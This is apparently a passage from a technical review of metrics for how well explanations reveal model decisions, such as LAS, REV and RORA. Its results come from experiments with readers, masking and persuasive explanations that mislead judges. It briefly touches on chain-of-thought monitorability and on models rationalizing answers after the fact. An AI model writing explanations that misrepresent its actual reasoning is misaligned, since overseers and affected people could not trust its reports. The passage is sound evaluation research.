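The grouping is crude when there are only two possible decisions. If the reader fails to identify a refusal from the letter, it must have guessed "approved", so the non-leaking group consists of letters that misled the reader and uninformative letters on which it guessed wrong. Uninformative letters on which it guessed right count as leaking. Hase and colleagues used tasks with three options, where this problem is smaller but still present. They also tried replacing the two groups with up to 100, based on the probability the reader assigned to the decision from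 the explanation alone. This typically changed the scores by less than one percentage point.

### What LAS found on early models

Hase and colleagues applied LAS to four ways of generating explanations with a 220-million-parameter version of T5, which is tiny by current standards. In the multitask design, one model learned labeling and explaining as two separate tasks. In the serial design, one model generated explanations and a second model took them as input to choose the label. Each design had a reasoning version and a rationalizing version. In the serial rationalizing version, the first model generated an explanation for every possible answer, much as NILE does, and the second model compared the answers along with their explanations.

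The table gives LAS in percentage points, the half-width of its 95 percent confidence interval, and the reader's accuracy when given both the case and the explanation. The CoS-E explanations are for the questions in the CommonsenseQA dataset.

| Explanations | SNLI: LAS | SNLI: accuracy | CommonsenseQA: LAS | CommonsenseQA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.31 ± 1.97 | 98.36 | 14.73 ± 3.84 | 90.11 |
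| Multitask, reasoning | −15.83 ± 1.81 | 93.72 | −7.07 ± 3.59 | 81.05 |
| Multitask, rationalizing | 4.34 ± 4.12 | 99.97 | −1.31 ± 4.04 | 92.31 |
| Serial, reasoning | 0.55 ± 0.87 | 93.87 | 3.76 ± 1.83 | 82.21 |
| Serial, rationalizing | 6.74 ± 4.53 | 99.84 | 10.32 ± 3.39 | 88.53 |

Accuracy and LAS differ most clearly for the multitask rationalizing model on CommonsenseQA. With its explanations, the reader correctly predicted 92.31 percent of the decisions, more than with those from any other source, but LAS was about zero. About 86 percent of these explanations leaked. In both the multitask and serial designs, the rationalizing version had a higher LAS than the reasoning version, although it had seen the answer it was explaining. The serial reasoning model's explanations tended to leak when the reader could already guess the decision from the case.

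These scores are less stable than their confidence intervals suggest. When Hase and colleagues retrained the models with two other random seeds, the multitask reasoning model scored −5.55 and −4.66 on SNLI, compared with −15.83 originally. When they used a different reader, RoBERTa-Large, the score for human explanations on SNLI fell from 4.31 to −1.09, with an interval that includes zero. The serial rationalizing model still had the highest average, but its interval extended nearly ten points on each side. The finding that some models reached human-level scores therefore depends partly on the reader.

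Three of the paper's authors, acting as expert readers, did T5's task on 600 items. Their results support the leakage measure more than the score itself. The people and T5 agreed fairly well on which explanations leaked, with a rank correlation of 0.53. The correlation was only 0.29 for the gain on individual items, which is −1, 0 or 1. The explanation improved T5's result on 159 items, but on 104 of these it made no difference to the people's result, often because they had already predicted the decision from the case. T5 did worse with the explanation on 85 items, but the people did worse on only 23 of these.

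Crowd workers' ratings matched neither measure of the gain. Hase and colleagues had them rate explanations from one to five for 200 items from each dataset, and told them to give low ratings to explanations that only repeated the answer. Even so, in a regression on the reader's three predictions, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the reader could name the decision from the explanation alone. This result depends on the regression. In the plain averages, ratings differed more by whether the reader succeeded with both the case and the explanation than by whether the explanation leaked the decision. LAS on individual items correlated poorly with the ratings.

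### From accuracy to usable information

LAS counts only right and wrong guesses. Suppose a reader who has the loan file thinks a refusal is 60 percent likely, and the letter raises this to 95 percent. Accuracy doesn't change, because the reader would have guessed "refused" anyway, but log loss falls by log₂(0.95/0.60) = 0.66 bits.

Rationale quality (RQ), which later papers credit to Wiegreffe and colleagues, has the same limitation and does not correct for leakage. It is the reader's accuracy with the case and the explanation minus their accuracy with the case alone. Accuracy here means matching the correct answer rather than the model's decision.

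V-information puts the idea of a gain in bits on a general footing. *V* is a family of possible readers, such as all the classifiers that a given model could become through training. The V-entropy of the decision *D*, given some material *C*, is the lowest average log loss that any reader in the family can reach with that material:

H_V(*D* | *C*) = inf over *f* in *V* of E[−log *f*(*D* | *C*)]

Conditional V-information is the amount by which the explanation *E* lowers this loss for readers who already have *C*:

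I_V(*E* → *D* | *C*) = H_V(*D* | *C*) − H_V(*D* | *C*, *E*)

If *C* stands for the case being decided, this quantity is the simulatability gain measured in information. It becomes ordinary conditional mutual information if *V* includes every possible function.

The limit on the reader matters because an explanation may contain nothing that an ideal reader could not work out. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proves that when an explanation is computed entirely from the case and the model's prediction, a reader who has both and can use them perfectly gains nothing from it. A real reader can still benefit. If a loan file contains 400 pages of bank statements, a letter that adds up the repayments helps a loan officer who has no time to do so, even though the information was already in the file. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026)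 makes the same point about monitors, which are models that check another model's work. An ideal monitor would do at least as well with the output as with the chain of thought, but a limited one may do better with the chain of thought because the relevant information is easier to extract.

*REV* used conditional V-information to ask how much an explanation adds to a "vacuous" rationale, the plain statement of case and label described in the previous section. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, it is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." If *b* is this empty statement, the score for one explanation is

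REV = log *g*(*d* | *e*, *b*) − log *g*′(*d* | *b*)

where *g* and *g*′ are two trained readers, one with the explanation and one without. An explanation that merely repeats the verdict should score about zero, since the empty statement already contains it. A positive score means that the explanation adds support for the label, and a negative score means that it points away from the label.

Human explanations had an average REV score of 0.79 in ECQA, 0.24 in CoS-E and 0.08 in e-SNLI. ECQA is a later and more detailed set of explanations for CommonsenseQA than CoS-E. Most explanations for e-SNLI, whether written by people or by models, only filled in a template such as "A implies B". Explanations that a model wrote after its answer scored higher than those it wrote before, both on REV and in crowd workers' ratings, while LAS and RQ gave the opposite order.

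An explanation can get a high REV score even when the answer it supports is wrong. *REV* applied the metric to chains of thought from the language models GPT-3 and LaMDA. GPT-3 answered 77 percent of the questions correctly and had an average REV score of 0.92, while LaMDA answered 59 percent correctly and averaged 0.99. Both models mostly gave reasons for the answers they chose, including the wrong ones.

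The empty statement is the weak point, because if it names the decision, a competent reader already knows the decision and no explanation can add anything. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) raises this objection and another: alongside the explanation, REV's reader gets the empty statement, whereas a person would normally have the case instead. In one of its experiments, an "explanation" that only restated the question got a REV score of 0.436, higher than any real explanation in its comparisons.

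### Training a reader to ignore the verdict

Jiang and colleagues' own metric, RORA, treats an explanation *R* as a mixture of leaking content *R*_L and everything else. It is meant to measure only what the rest contributes for a reader who has the case *X*:

I_V(*R* without *R*_L → *D* | *X*)

Nobody can cleanly split a text into these two parts, so RORA approximates the result by training a reader model to ignore the words that give the verdict away.

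1. A small classifier learns to predict decisions from the letters alone. The experimenter calculates how much each word contributes to its predictions, averages this over all letters, and marks the words above a threshold. Jiang and colleagues chose a small model on purpose, because it cannot follow much reasoning and has to rely on shortcuts such as "declined".
2. A second model fills the marked places again, once to suit a refusal and once to suit an approval. "We have declined your application" also becomes "We have approved your application", but the recorded decision remains a refusal. Words that have little to do with the decision usually come back unchanged.
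3. The final reader trains on all the versions together. A penalty, called invariant risk minimization, pushes it towards predictions that work equally well in every version. Since the marked words now appear with the wrong decision as often as with the right one, they are no longer useful.

The score is the average of log *p*(*d* | *x*, *e*) for this reader minus log *p*(*d* | *x*) for a reader without explanations. At this stage both readers see the original cases, and the explanations are unedited.

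Jiang and colleagues compared the metrics on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. For the question of whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the human explanation lists three facts: he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. The researchers also made three texts that give the answer away. One added "The answer is True" to the facts, one turned the question and answer into a statement, and one contained only "The answer is True". A good metric should score the facts about the same with and without the added verdict, and score the other two texts much lower.

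| Metric | Facts | Facts and verdict | Restated question and answer | Verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| RORA without its protections | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| RQ | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |

The metrics use different scales, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. Only RORA gives the expected pattern. LAS is undefined for the two kinds of text that state the verdict, because every such text leaks. Where LAS is defined, it scores the empty restatement above the facts. REV scores the bare verdict highest. On ECQA, where the possible answers differ from question to question, REV ranked the texts as intended, but LAS scored the bare verdict highest.

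RORA's advantage is smaller for explanations that models wrote. Jiang and colleagues gave four models each question with its answer and had them explain the answer. Crowd workers then rated, on a scale from −1 to 3, how much the explanations added beyond restating the question and answer.

| | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 2 7B | Flan-T5 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 2.69 | 2.32 | 1.16 | 0.39 |
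| RORA | 0.283 | 0.253 | 0.100 | 0.061 |
| RORA without its protections | 0.501 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.102 |
| RQ | 0.316 | 0.311 | 0.121 | 0.071 |
| LAS | 0.161 | 0.215 | 0.084 | 0.027 |
| REV | −0.066 | −0.083 | −0.035 | −0.013 |

RORA ranks the models in the same order as the human ratings, but so does RQ, a much simpler metric. For individual explanations, RORA's correlation with the ratings was 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV. Even 0.36 is modest, and the raters were asked a question that closely matched what RORA is designed to measure. The models are several generations old, so the scores are more useful for comparing metrics than for judging how well current models explain themselves.

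The protections lowered GPT-4's score from 0.501 to 0.283 but barely changed the score of the human-written facts, so GPT-4's explanations evidently gave away more of the answer than those facts did. Part of the remaining 0.283 may still come from paraphrases that the small classifier missed.

The penalty strength the experimenter chooses also affects the result. Facts with an added verdict still scored higher than facts alone when the penalty was weak. When it was very strong, the reader stopped using the explanations and all scores fell towards zero. Between these extremes, the ranking stayed the same over a wide range of strengths.

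StrategyQA suits this method because the words "true" and "false" have little to do with the subject of a question. But in lending, the word "arrears" may appear almost only in refusals, because arrears are a common reason to refuse a loan. A small classifier would mark "arrears" just as it marks "declined". The second model would then replace the word when writing for an approval, and the final reader would learn to ignore a real reason.

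Not every later metric corrects for leakage. *Chart-RVR* (2025), which trains models to answer questions about charts, scores an explanation by how much it raises a large model's log-probability for the correct answer. This is an information-based version of RQ. It has no term for leakage, so an explanation can score well by stating the answer without giving a reason. Even so, ordinary chain-of-thought explanations lowered the large model's confidence in the correct answer.

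### Removing the leaking words

Masking the words that state the decision is the simplest remedy. It needs no second model to rewrite the text, and an experimenter can check whether those words are gone, but the remaining text may still reveal the decision.

*Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (2026) tested four strengths of masking on 60 explanations of chess moves. The lightest removed the chosen move and obvious labels for it, and stronger versions also removed other chess notation or the names of squares. An automatic detector still flagged about 57 percent of the explanations after each of the three weaker versions, because phrases such as "move the king in front of the pawn" remained. The strongest version removed everything the detector looks for, but the paper warns that a description of the strategy can narrow down the move without naming a piece or a square.

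A document's structure may give away its label. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026) masked the names of the possible labels in court documents that models had to classify. After masking, a simple scan for those names did no better than always choosing the most common label. The paper deliberately left other clues in place, such as a case-number prefix in Lithuanian files that correlates with the label, so it treats accuracy after masking as an upper limit on what the models do beyond finding the name. The same limit applies to masked explanations, although the documents here were the models' inputs.

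A blank can reveal the word it hides. As Jiang and colleagues point out, English puts negation next to an auxiliary verb, so a reader of "The applicant did [blank] meet the income requirement" can guess that the missing word is "not". Training a reader on both masked and unmasked texts doesn't help, because the reader can learn to use the verdict where it is visible and the reasons where it isn't. RORA therefore replaces the words that reveal the verdict with words that suit the opposite decision.

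Masking can also remove too much. If the experimenter blanks every word that predicts a refusal, the letter about repayments may lose "60 percent" and "limit", and the reader will fail to predict the decision because the reason is missing. A drop in the score after masking can therefore come from removing the leaked verdict, removing the reasons for it, or both.

Masking words can remove clues to the answer, but it also makes a text harder to judge. A control can help separate the two effects. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) masked names in 2,795 factual claims to test whether a model was checking the claims or remembering their outcomes. As a control, the study ran the same test on GPT-2, a model too old to have seen the outcomes. Masking lowered the first model's accuracy by only 0.032, because it correctly identified fewer claims of one kind (true or false) but more of the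 other. The study also compared the change in confidence on true claims with the change on false ones, to cancel any general shift towards "true" or "false". For loan letters, an experimenter could mask an equal number of words that don't reveal the verdict and measure how much the score drops.

Another option is to leave the text alone and drop the cases that leak. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) did this when measuring how useful a model's partial reasoning is to another model. Its leak detectors used fixed rules for mathematics problems and a language model for science and law-school admission questions. Tested against hand-labeled sentences, the detectors had F1 scores of 0.82, 0.75 and 0.70. F1 accounts for both missed leaks and false alarms, and these scores mean that some leaks get through. Dropping cases also changes the sample. Hase and colleagues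 estimated that 97 percent of e-SNLI explanations leak, and the remaining 3 percent are unlikely to be typical.

Changing how the model writes its explanations may not make them less dependent on the answer. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) studies models that are given the answer, write an outline and then write reasoning to match it. It shows that removing every trace of the answer from the outline does not necessarily reduce the total dependence on the answer, because the dependence can reappear in the reasoning.

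Some leakage comes from what the explanation omits, so there is no word to mask. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, show this for explanations that highlight parts of the input instead of describing reasons in new words. In their example, a discharge note states that a patient "denies chest pain". If the explanation leaves out "denies", the chance of readmission may appear to be 80 percent when the full note supports only 55. They prove that an explanation selected with knowledge of the correct label can predict the label better than the complete input does. A rationalizing letter could have the same effect by listing the applicant's debts and leaving out her savings. Every sentence would give a real reason, but the selection would make the refusal look more certain than the full file does.

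### Making the verdict useless to the reader

An experimenter can also show the reader the verdict from the start, instead of hiding it, and ask about something else. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* does this in the two-phase design described earlier, so an explanation that only repeats the original answer gives the reader nothing new.

Sia and colleagues test explanations without a reader. They use the explanation to alter the original case, work out by logic what the new decision should be, and check whether the model gives that answer. Suppose the model decides that a picture entails "The dog is barking at the girl" and gives the explanation "The dog is an animal". Replacing "dog" with "animal" gives "The animal is barking at the girl". If the model's decisions are consistent with its explanation, it should again answer entailment.

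For a contradiction, the explanation takes the form "A is not B", and replacing one with the other should change the answer to entailment. A neutral pair produces two altered cases, one that should become entailment and one that should stay neutral. The score is 1 minus the distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the expected answer. The altered sentence keeps the original's form, so the model's input never includes the typical wording of a contradiction explanation.

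To test their score, Sia and colleagues had people write altered sentences and label them. They then checked how well various metrics separated the cases where the model agreed with the people from those where it disagreed. On a statistic equivalent to AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, the best version of their score got between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of case, and LAS got between 0.41 and 0.59. They acknowledge that the comparison favors their method, because the task closely resembles how they calculate the score. They had also removed cases in which most people disagreed with the answer that logic predicted, and without that filter the results were negative.

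A second experiment is stronger evidence against LAS. Sia and colleagues had a generator write some explanations from the picture, the sentence and the label, and others from the label alone. Explanations written from the label alone cannot describe why the model made a particular decision, but they had a slightly higher LAS, 0.068 compared with 0.047. Their logical score was lower, −0.245 compared with 0.126.

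The method depends on a correct rewrite, and simple substitution often fails. In an example from Sia and colleagues, applying the explanation "A tire swing is usually installed outside" to "the boy is outside" produces "the boy is a tire swing". They used a language model with 2.7 billion parameters to rewrite sentences in two steps, and its output resembled human rewrites but did not always match them. A current model would probably make fewer such mistakes.

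Better rewriting would not solve the other difficulty, the assumption that the stated relation is enough to explain the decision. Suppose a model sees a picture of a girl leaning over an object, rejects "A boy runs into a wall", and explains that "A girl is not a boy". The swap gives "A girl runs into a wall", which is still false. If the model correctly rejected this sentence too, its explanation would get a low score, even though it gave a true reason for the first decision and only left out another. The rules also exist only for judgments of entailment, contradiction and neutrality. A refusal letter that cites an applicant's debts contains no statement that one thing is or is not another, so there is nothing to swap.

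## What the reader already knows

Even when an explanation doesn't reveal the decision, a reader can sometimes predict it without using the stated reasons. For example, a lender's refusal letter might read, "The applicant earns 1,900 euros a month and has defaulted on two loans since 2023. We gave particular weight to how long the applicant has lived at the current address." A reader will predict a refusal because most lenders turn down people with two recent defaults. The reader doesn't need the sentence about the address, which is the only reason the letter gives, to make that prediction.

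This reader decided the case independently and happened to reach the same decision as the bank's model. The explanation-only test withholds the loan file to prevent this, but a letter that repeats the main facts gives the reader part of the file anyway. Readers who know more about lending need fewer of those facts to decide the case themselves.

### A summary without the reasons

A facts-only control measures how well a reader can predict the decision from the facts alone. A second model rewrites each letter as a neutral list of the facts it mentions, leaving out the verdict, loaded words such as "only" or "excessive", and any claim about what mattered. The letter above becomes "Monthly income: 1,900 euros. Defaults since 2023: two", plus "Time at current address: eight months" if the letter gave that figure. The same kind of reader then predicts the decision from the list. If it predicts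 better from the letters, the difference comes from something the list omits, such as the reasons or a hint of the verdict left after masking.

The list still reflects the deciding model's choice of facts, which can reveal the decision. To check for this, the experimenter can have a model that has seen neither the letter nor the decision write a summary of the loan file about as long as the list. If a reader's balanced accuracy is 85 percent with the letters, 81 percent with the lists and 74 percent with the summaries, the choice of facts accounts for about seven points, and the reasons, together with any remaining leakage, account for four.

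A small difference between letters and lists doesn't mean the letters are bad, because the facts can be the reason, as in "Repayments take up 60 percent of income, and the bank's limit is 40 percent". The control is most informative when the deciding model departs from ordinary practice. If the bank's model approved someone with two defaults because she had lived at one address for 20 years, a reader who judged the facts by normal standards would predict a refusal, while a reader who used the stated reason might predict correctly.

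### A reader that solves the task itself

Most evidence that language models take this route as readers comes from tests of text classifiers. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) had language models predict a classifier's labels using "concepts", patterns in the classifier's internal activity. The explanations described each concept mainly by the words that activated it most strongly. The reader first got a description of the task and, in some conditions, the main concepts for each class. In most conditions it then saw example texts with the classifier's labels, sometimes with the concepts behind each label. It then predicted the labels of new texts without explanations of those texts, because these could have revealed the labels.

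When the reader was GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and could see the real class names, the explanations did not significantly change its score. *ConSim* suggests that the model was taking a shortcut and ignoring the concepts.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché and colleagues, September 2026) repeated the experiment with other classifiers and readers on six datasets of film reviews, news, biographies and short emotional messages. The ranking of the explanation methods was broadly the same. The paper also added two kinds of explanation: weights showing which words influenced a label, and free-text rationales. A separate small language model wrote the rationales, so their results don't directly concern models that explain their own decisions.

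They compared seven prompts. Each described the task and named the classes, and none explained the text that the reader had to label.

| Prompt | Concepts for each class | Examples with the classifier's labels | Explanation of each example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class names only | No | No | None |
| Examples | No | Yes | None |
| Concepts | Yes | No | None |
| Concepts and examples | Yes | Yes | None |
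| Concepts and explained examples | Yes | Yes | Concepts |
| Word weights | No | Yes | Word weights |
| Rationales | No | Yes | Free text |

With the class names only, readers scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Because half of the classifier's labels were wrong, always giving the correct label would have earned only about 0.5. To reach 0.7, even a reader that matched all of the classifier's correct labels would also have had to match 40 percent of its mistakes:

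0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

The readers knew nothing about the classifier, so they must have made many of the same mistakes. Ambiguous texts are one possible cause, since a biography of a surgeon who teaches at a university might lead both models to answer "professor". A reader that solves the task imperfectly can therefore score above 0.5 even when the classifier's right and wrong decisions are balanced.

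The explanations added little for three of the four readers (Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4), whose average scores were mostly between 0.64 and 0.68 whichever prompt they got. Concepts generally added one to three points over the matching prompt without explanations. Word weights significantly helped only Qwen, and rationales did not reliably improve scores for any of the three. The fourth reader, Llama-3.1-8B, was the weakest and scored lower with explanations in all five comparisons, and the drop was significant in four.

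Poché and colleagues propose that the readers mostly relied on what they already knew about the task. On average, any two prompts produced the same prediction 77 to 90 percent of the time. On the IMDB film reviews, the readers were classifying the reviews themselves. Those given only the class names matched the correct label more than 90 percent of the time, while agreement with the classifier was between 45 and 53 percent across prompts.

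The quality of the explanations often made no difference either. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the class "dentist" with words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as words that counted against it, yet both methods scored 0.712. Explanations helped most with emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where readers did worse on their own.

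Telling the reader to reproduce the classifier's label, even when it disagreed, generally lowered the score.

The paper warns that these results don't prove the readers made no use of the explanations. The explanations may have contained little that the readers needed, or the readers may have ignored useful information because classifying the text was easier. The readers had at most 15 billion parameters, did not reason before answering, and worked on tasks they had probably seen in training. A larger model might make more use of an explanation, but it would also be better at solving the task.

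Poché and colleagues recommend including extra cases that the deciding model got wrong, because knowing the task helps least there. They also recommend choosing new or difficult tasks. For the bank, a rule that refuses anyone who has changed employer twice in a year would make a better test than a standard limit on debt. They advise using several readers, preferably more capable ones, reporting each separately, and running enough repetitions for stable estimates. They also recommend reporting effect sizes along with statistical significance, since many of the gains they found were significant but tiny.

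### Hiding the class names

*ConSim* tried to block the shortcut by replacing names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0", so a reader that gets neither examples nor explanations can only guess. With these labels, explanations clearly improved GPT-4o-mini's score.

But the reader now has to learn both what each label means and how the classifier assigns it. An explanation can raise the score by supplying only the meaning. Poché and colleagues showed this with a baseline that explained each label only by giving the name of its class. When readers could already see the class names, the baseline's average score was within 0.002 of the score without explanations. When the names were hidden, it scored highest, 0.138 above no explanation and 0.022 above the best real method.

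The baseline tells the reader which class each label stands for, so the reader can again solve the task directly, without learning anything about how the classifier decides. The best real method may succeed partly for the same reason, since "Dentistry" and "teeth" identify the hidden class almost as clearly as "dentist" does. Removing the class names from the explanations would leave such clues in place, so the paper recommends including such a baseline in any test with anonymous labels.

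Calling approvals "A" and refusals "B" in the loan test would have the same weakness. After a few letters marked "B" that were about defaults, a reader would know that "B" meant refusal and could judge the remaining applicants by ordinary lending standards.

### People, prompted models and trained readers

Model readers became popular largely because they are cheap. *ConSim* covered 24,560 experimental settings with GPT-4o-mini for about seven dollars, while Hase and Bansal's 2020 study used 32 students. A trained reader is also cheap to run, but the experimenter may have to retrain it for a deciding model that writes differently.

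A trained reader's score also depends partly on how well the reader learns. *Investigating LLM-as-a-Judge for Explanation Evaluation* (Urban, 2026) raises this concern about earlier work with "student" models. A prompted reader may have preferences unrelated to the deciding model.

Urban gave a judge model with eight billion parameters a news article and five summaries, and asked it to pick the one written by DistilBART, a small summarization model. The judge had seen examples of DistilBART's summaries, but it chose correctly only 6.4 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing. A score so far below chance suggests the judge consistently preferred something else, and it chose the summary by Llama 3, the most fluent of the five, in more than 80 percent of cases. In one case, it accurately described DistilBART's style as concise and plain, then attributed that style to the Llama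 3 summary.

Explanations that identified the influential sentences or phrases in the article raised accuracy to at most 8.6 percent, a gain within the variation between runs. Urban removed the Llama 3 summaries to test whether the judge, which was built on a Llama model, favored summaries from its own model family. The judge then most often chose the human-written summaries. The experiment tested only one small reader, and the explanations were at a disadvantage because they described the article's content, which all the good summaries shared, while DistilBART's summaries differed from the others mainly in style.

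People also bring their own knowledge, and studies often recruit those who have a lot of it. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?* (2025), which compared model judges with people, had 38 participants, mostly researchers and students. At least 32 of them had a master's degree or a doctorate. A loan applicant might need much more help from an explanation than these participants would.

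The way the experimenter presents the material affects prompted readers, much as stock phrases affect trained ones. When Poché and colleagues put each example next to its label and explanation, described in words how important each concept was, and asked for one prediction at a time, scores rose significantly for eight of ten prompt types. Rankings were still similar under the old and new layouts, with a correlation of 0.87, so comparisons between methods seem more reliable than the scores themselves.

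Evidence on whether models can stand in for people is mixed. In the expert-reader check of leakage-adjusted simulatability, people and T5 agreed only weakly on which individual explanations helped. Studies of newer models have mostly compared overall conclusions. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated one user study with seven language models in place of the participants. The models reproduced most of its conclusions, but how closely they matched people varied with the model and with settings such as memory and output variability.

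*Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) objects that this was a single study in one domain, and that reproducing an effect doesn't show that a model would rank several explanations the way people do. It extends the comparison to five human studies and 14 models, and measures how closely the models' rankings agree with people's. *ConSim* relies on the 2024 result to justify using models as readers, but concedes that there is "no actual proof" that people would produce a similar ranking.

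Agreement between model readers can't settle this. GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini models ranked the methods in *ConSim* almost identically, and three of the readers in the 2026 replication gave the same prediction about 85 percent of the time. They might agree because they all solve the task the same way, and then an ensemble of them would keep the shortcut. An experimenter who uses model readers on a large sample should have people read at least part of it.

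### Accepting more answers without judging them better

Readers sometimes disregard what they know. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models that can process both images and text. Each model judged whether answers to questions about images, such as charts or medical scans, were correct. The main set had 84 correct and 96 incorrect answers. The researchers presented each answer alone or with a supporting explanation: a plain justification, a chain of thought, or an argument that used a persuasion technique such as flattery or an appeal to authority.

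The judges were trying to identify correct answers, not another model's decisions, so this is not a simulatability test. It does show how an explanation can influence a reader who also has the evidence.

| Average over 14 judges | No explanation | Plain justification | Chain of thought | Persuasive argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrect answers rejected | 42.4% | 29.7% | 28.6% | 29.9% |
| Correct answers rejected | 23.3% | 12.6% | 11.7% | 12.6% |

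The judges became more willing to accept answers of both kinds. Signal detection theory separates this willingness from the ability to tell correct and incorrect answers apart. If *r*₁ is the share of incorrect answers that a judge rejects, *r*₀ is the share of correct answers it rejects, and *z* converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal distribution, then

*d*′ = *z*(*r*₁) − *z*(*r*₀)

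*c* = ½ [*z*(*r*₁) + *z*(*r*₀)]

A higher *d*′ means better discrimination, and a lower *c* means a lower threshold for accepting an answer. For the average rates in the table, a plain justification raises *d*′ only from 0.54 to 0.61 but lowers *c* from −0.46 to −0.84. When Cai and colleagues calculated both measures separately for each judge, *c* fell by an average of 0.39 to 0.45, depending on the type of explanation, and *d*′ rose by an average of 0.04 to 0.09. The confidence intervals for the change in *d*′ include zero and are fairly wide, so the explanations may have improved or harmed discrimination somewhat. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, because accepting more correct answers nearly made up for accepting more incorrect ones.

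Knowing the answer only partly protected the judges from persuasive explanations. On a separate set of easy questions, they answered 93.2 percent correctly when asked directly. They rejected 84 percent of deliberately wrong answers that came without an explanation, but only about 77 percent of those that came with a persuasive one. The readers of the text classifiers had barely responded to explanations, perhaps because those explanations concerned other texts or the classifier in general. Here, each explanation argued for the answer the judge had to assess. A loan reader who gets both the file and the letter is in a similar position to these judges.

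In the same way, letters could make a reader more or less willing to guess that a loan was approved, and overall accuracy can hide this shift. Reporting the share of correct guesses for each outcome, or *d*′ (sensitivity) and *c* (response bias), would reveal it.

Cai and colleagues used two control texts that would also suit the loan test. The first was an empty explanation, which mentioned "key visual elements" and "a coherent interpretation" without describing anything in the image. Unlike the "vacuous" rationales in *REV*, which state the answer, this text supported no answer. It moved the judges slightly towards rejection, raising *c* by 0.08. The second was a chain of thought from another question in the same field, so a question about national incomes might come with reasoning about disease in Tajikistan. This raised *c* by 0.95 and increased the share of correct answers that the judges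 rejected by 30.7 percentage points. Merely adding text did not make the judges more accepting, so the content of the plausible explanations evidently mattered.

When GPT-5.6 Luna was the judge, a plain justification raised *d*′ by 0.50, but an empty explanation raised it by 0.29. More than half of the improvement may therefore have had nothing to do with reasons, which is why the empty control is needed.

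In the loan test, the empty letter could tell every applicant that the bank "considered all relevant circumstances", and the mismatched letter could be one written for another applicant for the same type of loan, as in the shuffling baseline. The empty letter should be as well written as the real ones. People who rated the texts for readability on a five-point scale gave the empty explanation 3.23, the mismatched ones 4.08, and the chains of thought and persuasive arguments an average of 4.75, so the empty explanation's style could account for some of its weaker effect on the judges.

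## Results from text detectors, court cases and automated graders

A detector of AI-written text has one of the highest scores on an explanation-only test. Su, Ye and colleagues (*READER*, 2026) trained a small language model to read a passage, write a few sentences of reasoning and then give a verdict of "HUMAN" or "AI". Its verdicts were correct for 95.3 percent of 9,600 test passages, half of them written by people. A simple classifier given only the reasoning could predict almost every verdict, including the wrong ones.

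### Recovering a detector's verdict

Su and colleagues used BERT, an older language model not involved in the detection, to turn each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text. A logistic regression then predicted READER's verdict from a weighted sum of these numbers. Every explanation included a statement supporting the verdict, such as "I judge it HUMAN", so they repeated the test with the label words masked.

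| READER's verdicts | Recovered from the full explanation | Recovered with label words masked |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.97% | 99.82% |
| Correct | 99.97% | 99.87% |
| Wrong | 98.90% | 97.80% |

AUROC was at least 0.998 in every condition.

Su and colleagues give no baseline for these scores, but their other results allow two rough ones. READER flagged 95.5 percent of the AI passages and 5 percent of the human ones, so its verdicts were split almost evenly, and always guessing the same verdict would score about 50 percent. The second baseline uses only the passages. The best of 15 existing detectors classified about 92 percent of them correctly, even with thresholds tuned on the test answers. It must have disagreed with READER on at least 3.3 percent of the passages, so it could have predicted at most 96.7 percent of READER's verdicts. The masked explanations therefore predicted those verdicts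 more reliably than any of these detectors could from the passages themselves.

READER's wrong verdicts are the more interesting test. When READER mistakes a person's text for AI writing, someone who worked out from the explanation that a person wrote it would predict the verdict incorrectly. The high score on these cases suggests that the explanations reflect READER's verdict rather than who wrote the text.

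The 98.90 percent score for wrong verdicts may be inflated, though, because Su and colleagues describe no split between training and test explanations. READER made about 450 errors on the test set, while the standard version of BERT produces 768 numbers for each text. With more numbers than cases, a logistic regression can fit almost any set of labels it has trained on. The overall score of 99.97 percent is also higher than the 99.92 percent weighted average of the scores for correct and wrong verdicts, so Su and colleagues may have fitted a separate classifier to the errors. If they also scored it on the explanations it had trained on, the 98.90 percent means little. The overall result is harder to dismiss, because 768 numbers per text are far too few for a logistic regression to fit 9,600 arbitrary labels.

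A mention of colloquial language in a masked explanation does not by itself reveal the verdict, because READER cited such language for opposite verdicts. It judged a short story about a vacation to be human-written, citing its "very simple, colloquial" sentences and personal voice. It judged a film review to be AI-written, citing a conversational tone and colloquialisms. GPT-5.2 also began its explanation of the vacation story with the very simple sentences, but it called them generic and concluded that an AI had written them.

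A trained classifier can learn that "generic", "polished" and "overly smooth" go with one verdict and "colloquial" and "spontaneity" with the other. These words evaluate the passage as much as they describe it, like "excessive" in a loan letter, and masking the label words does not remove them.

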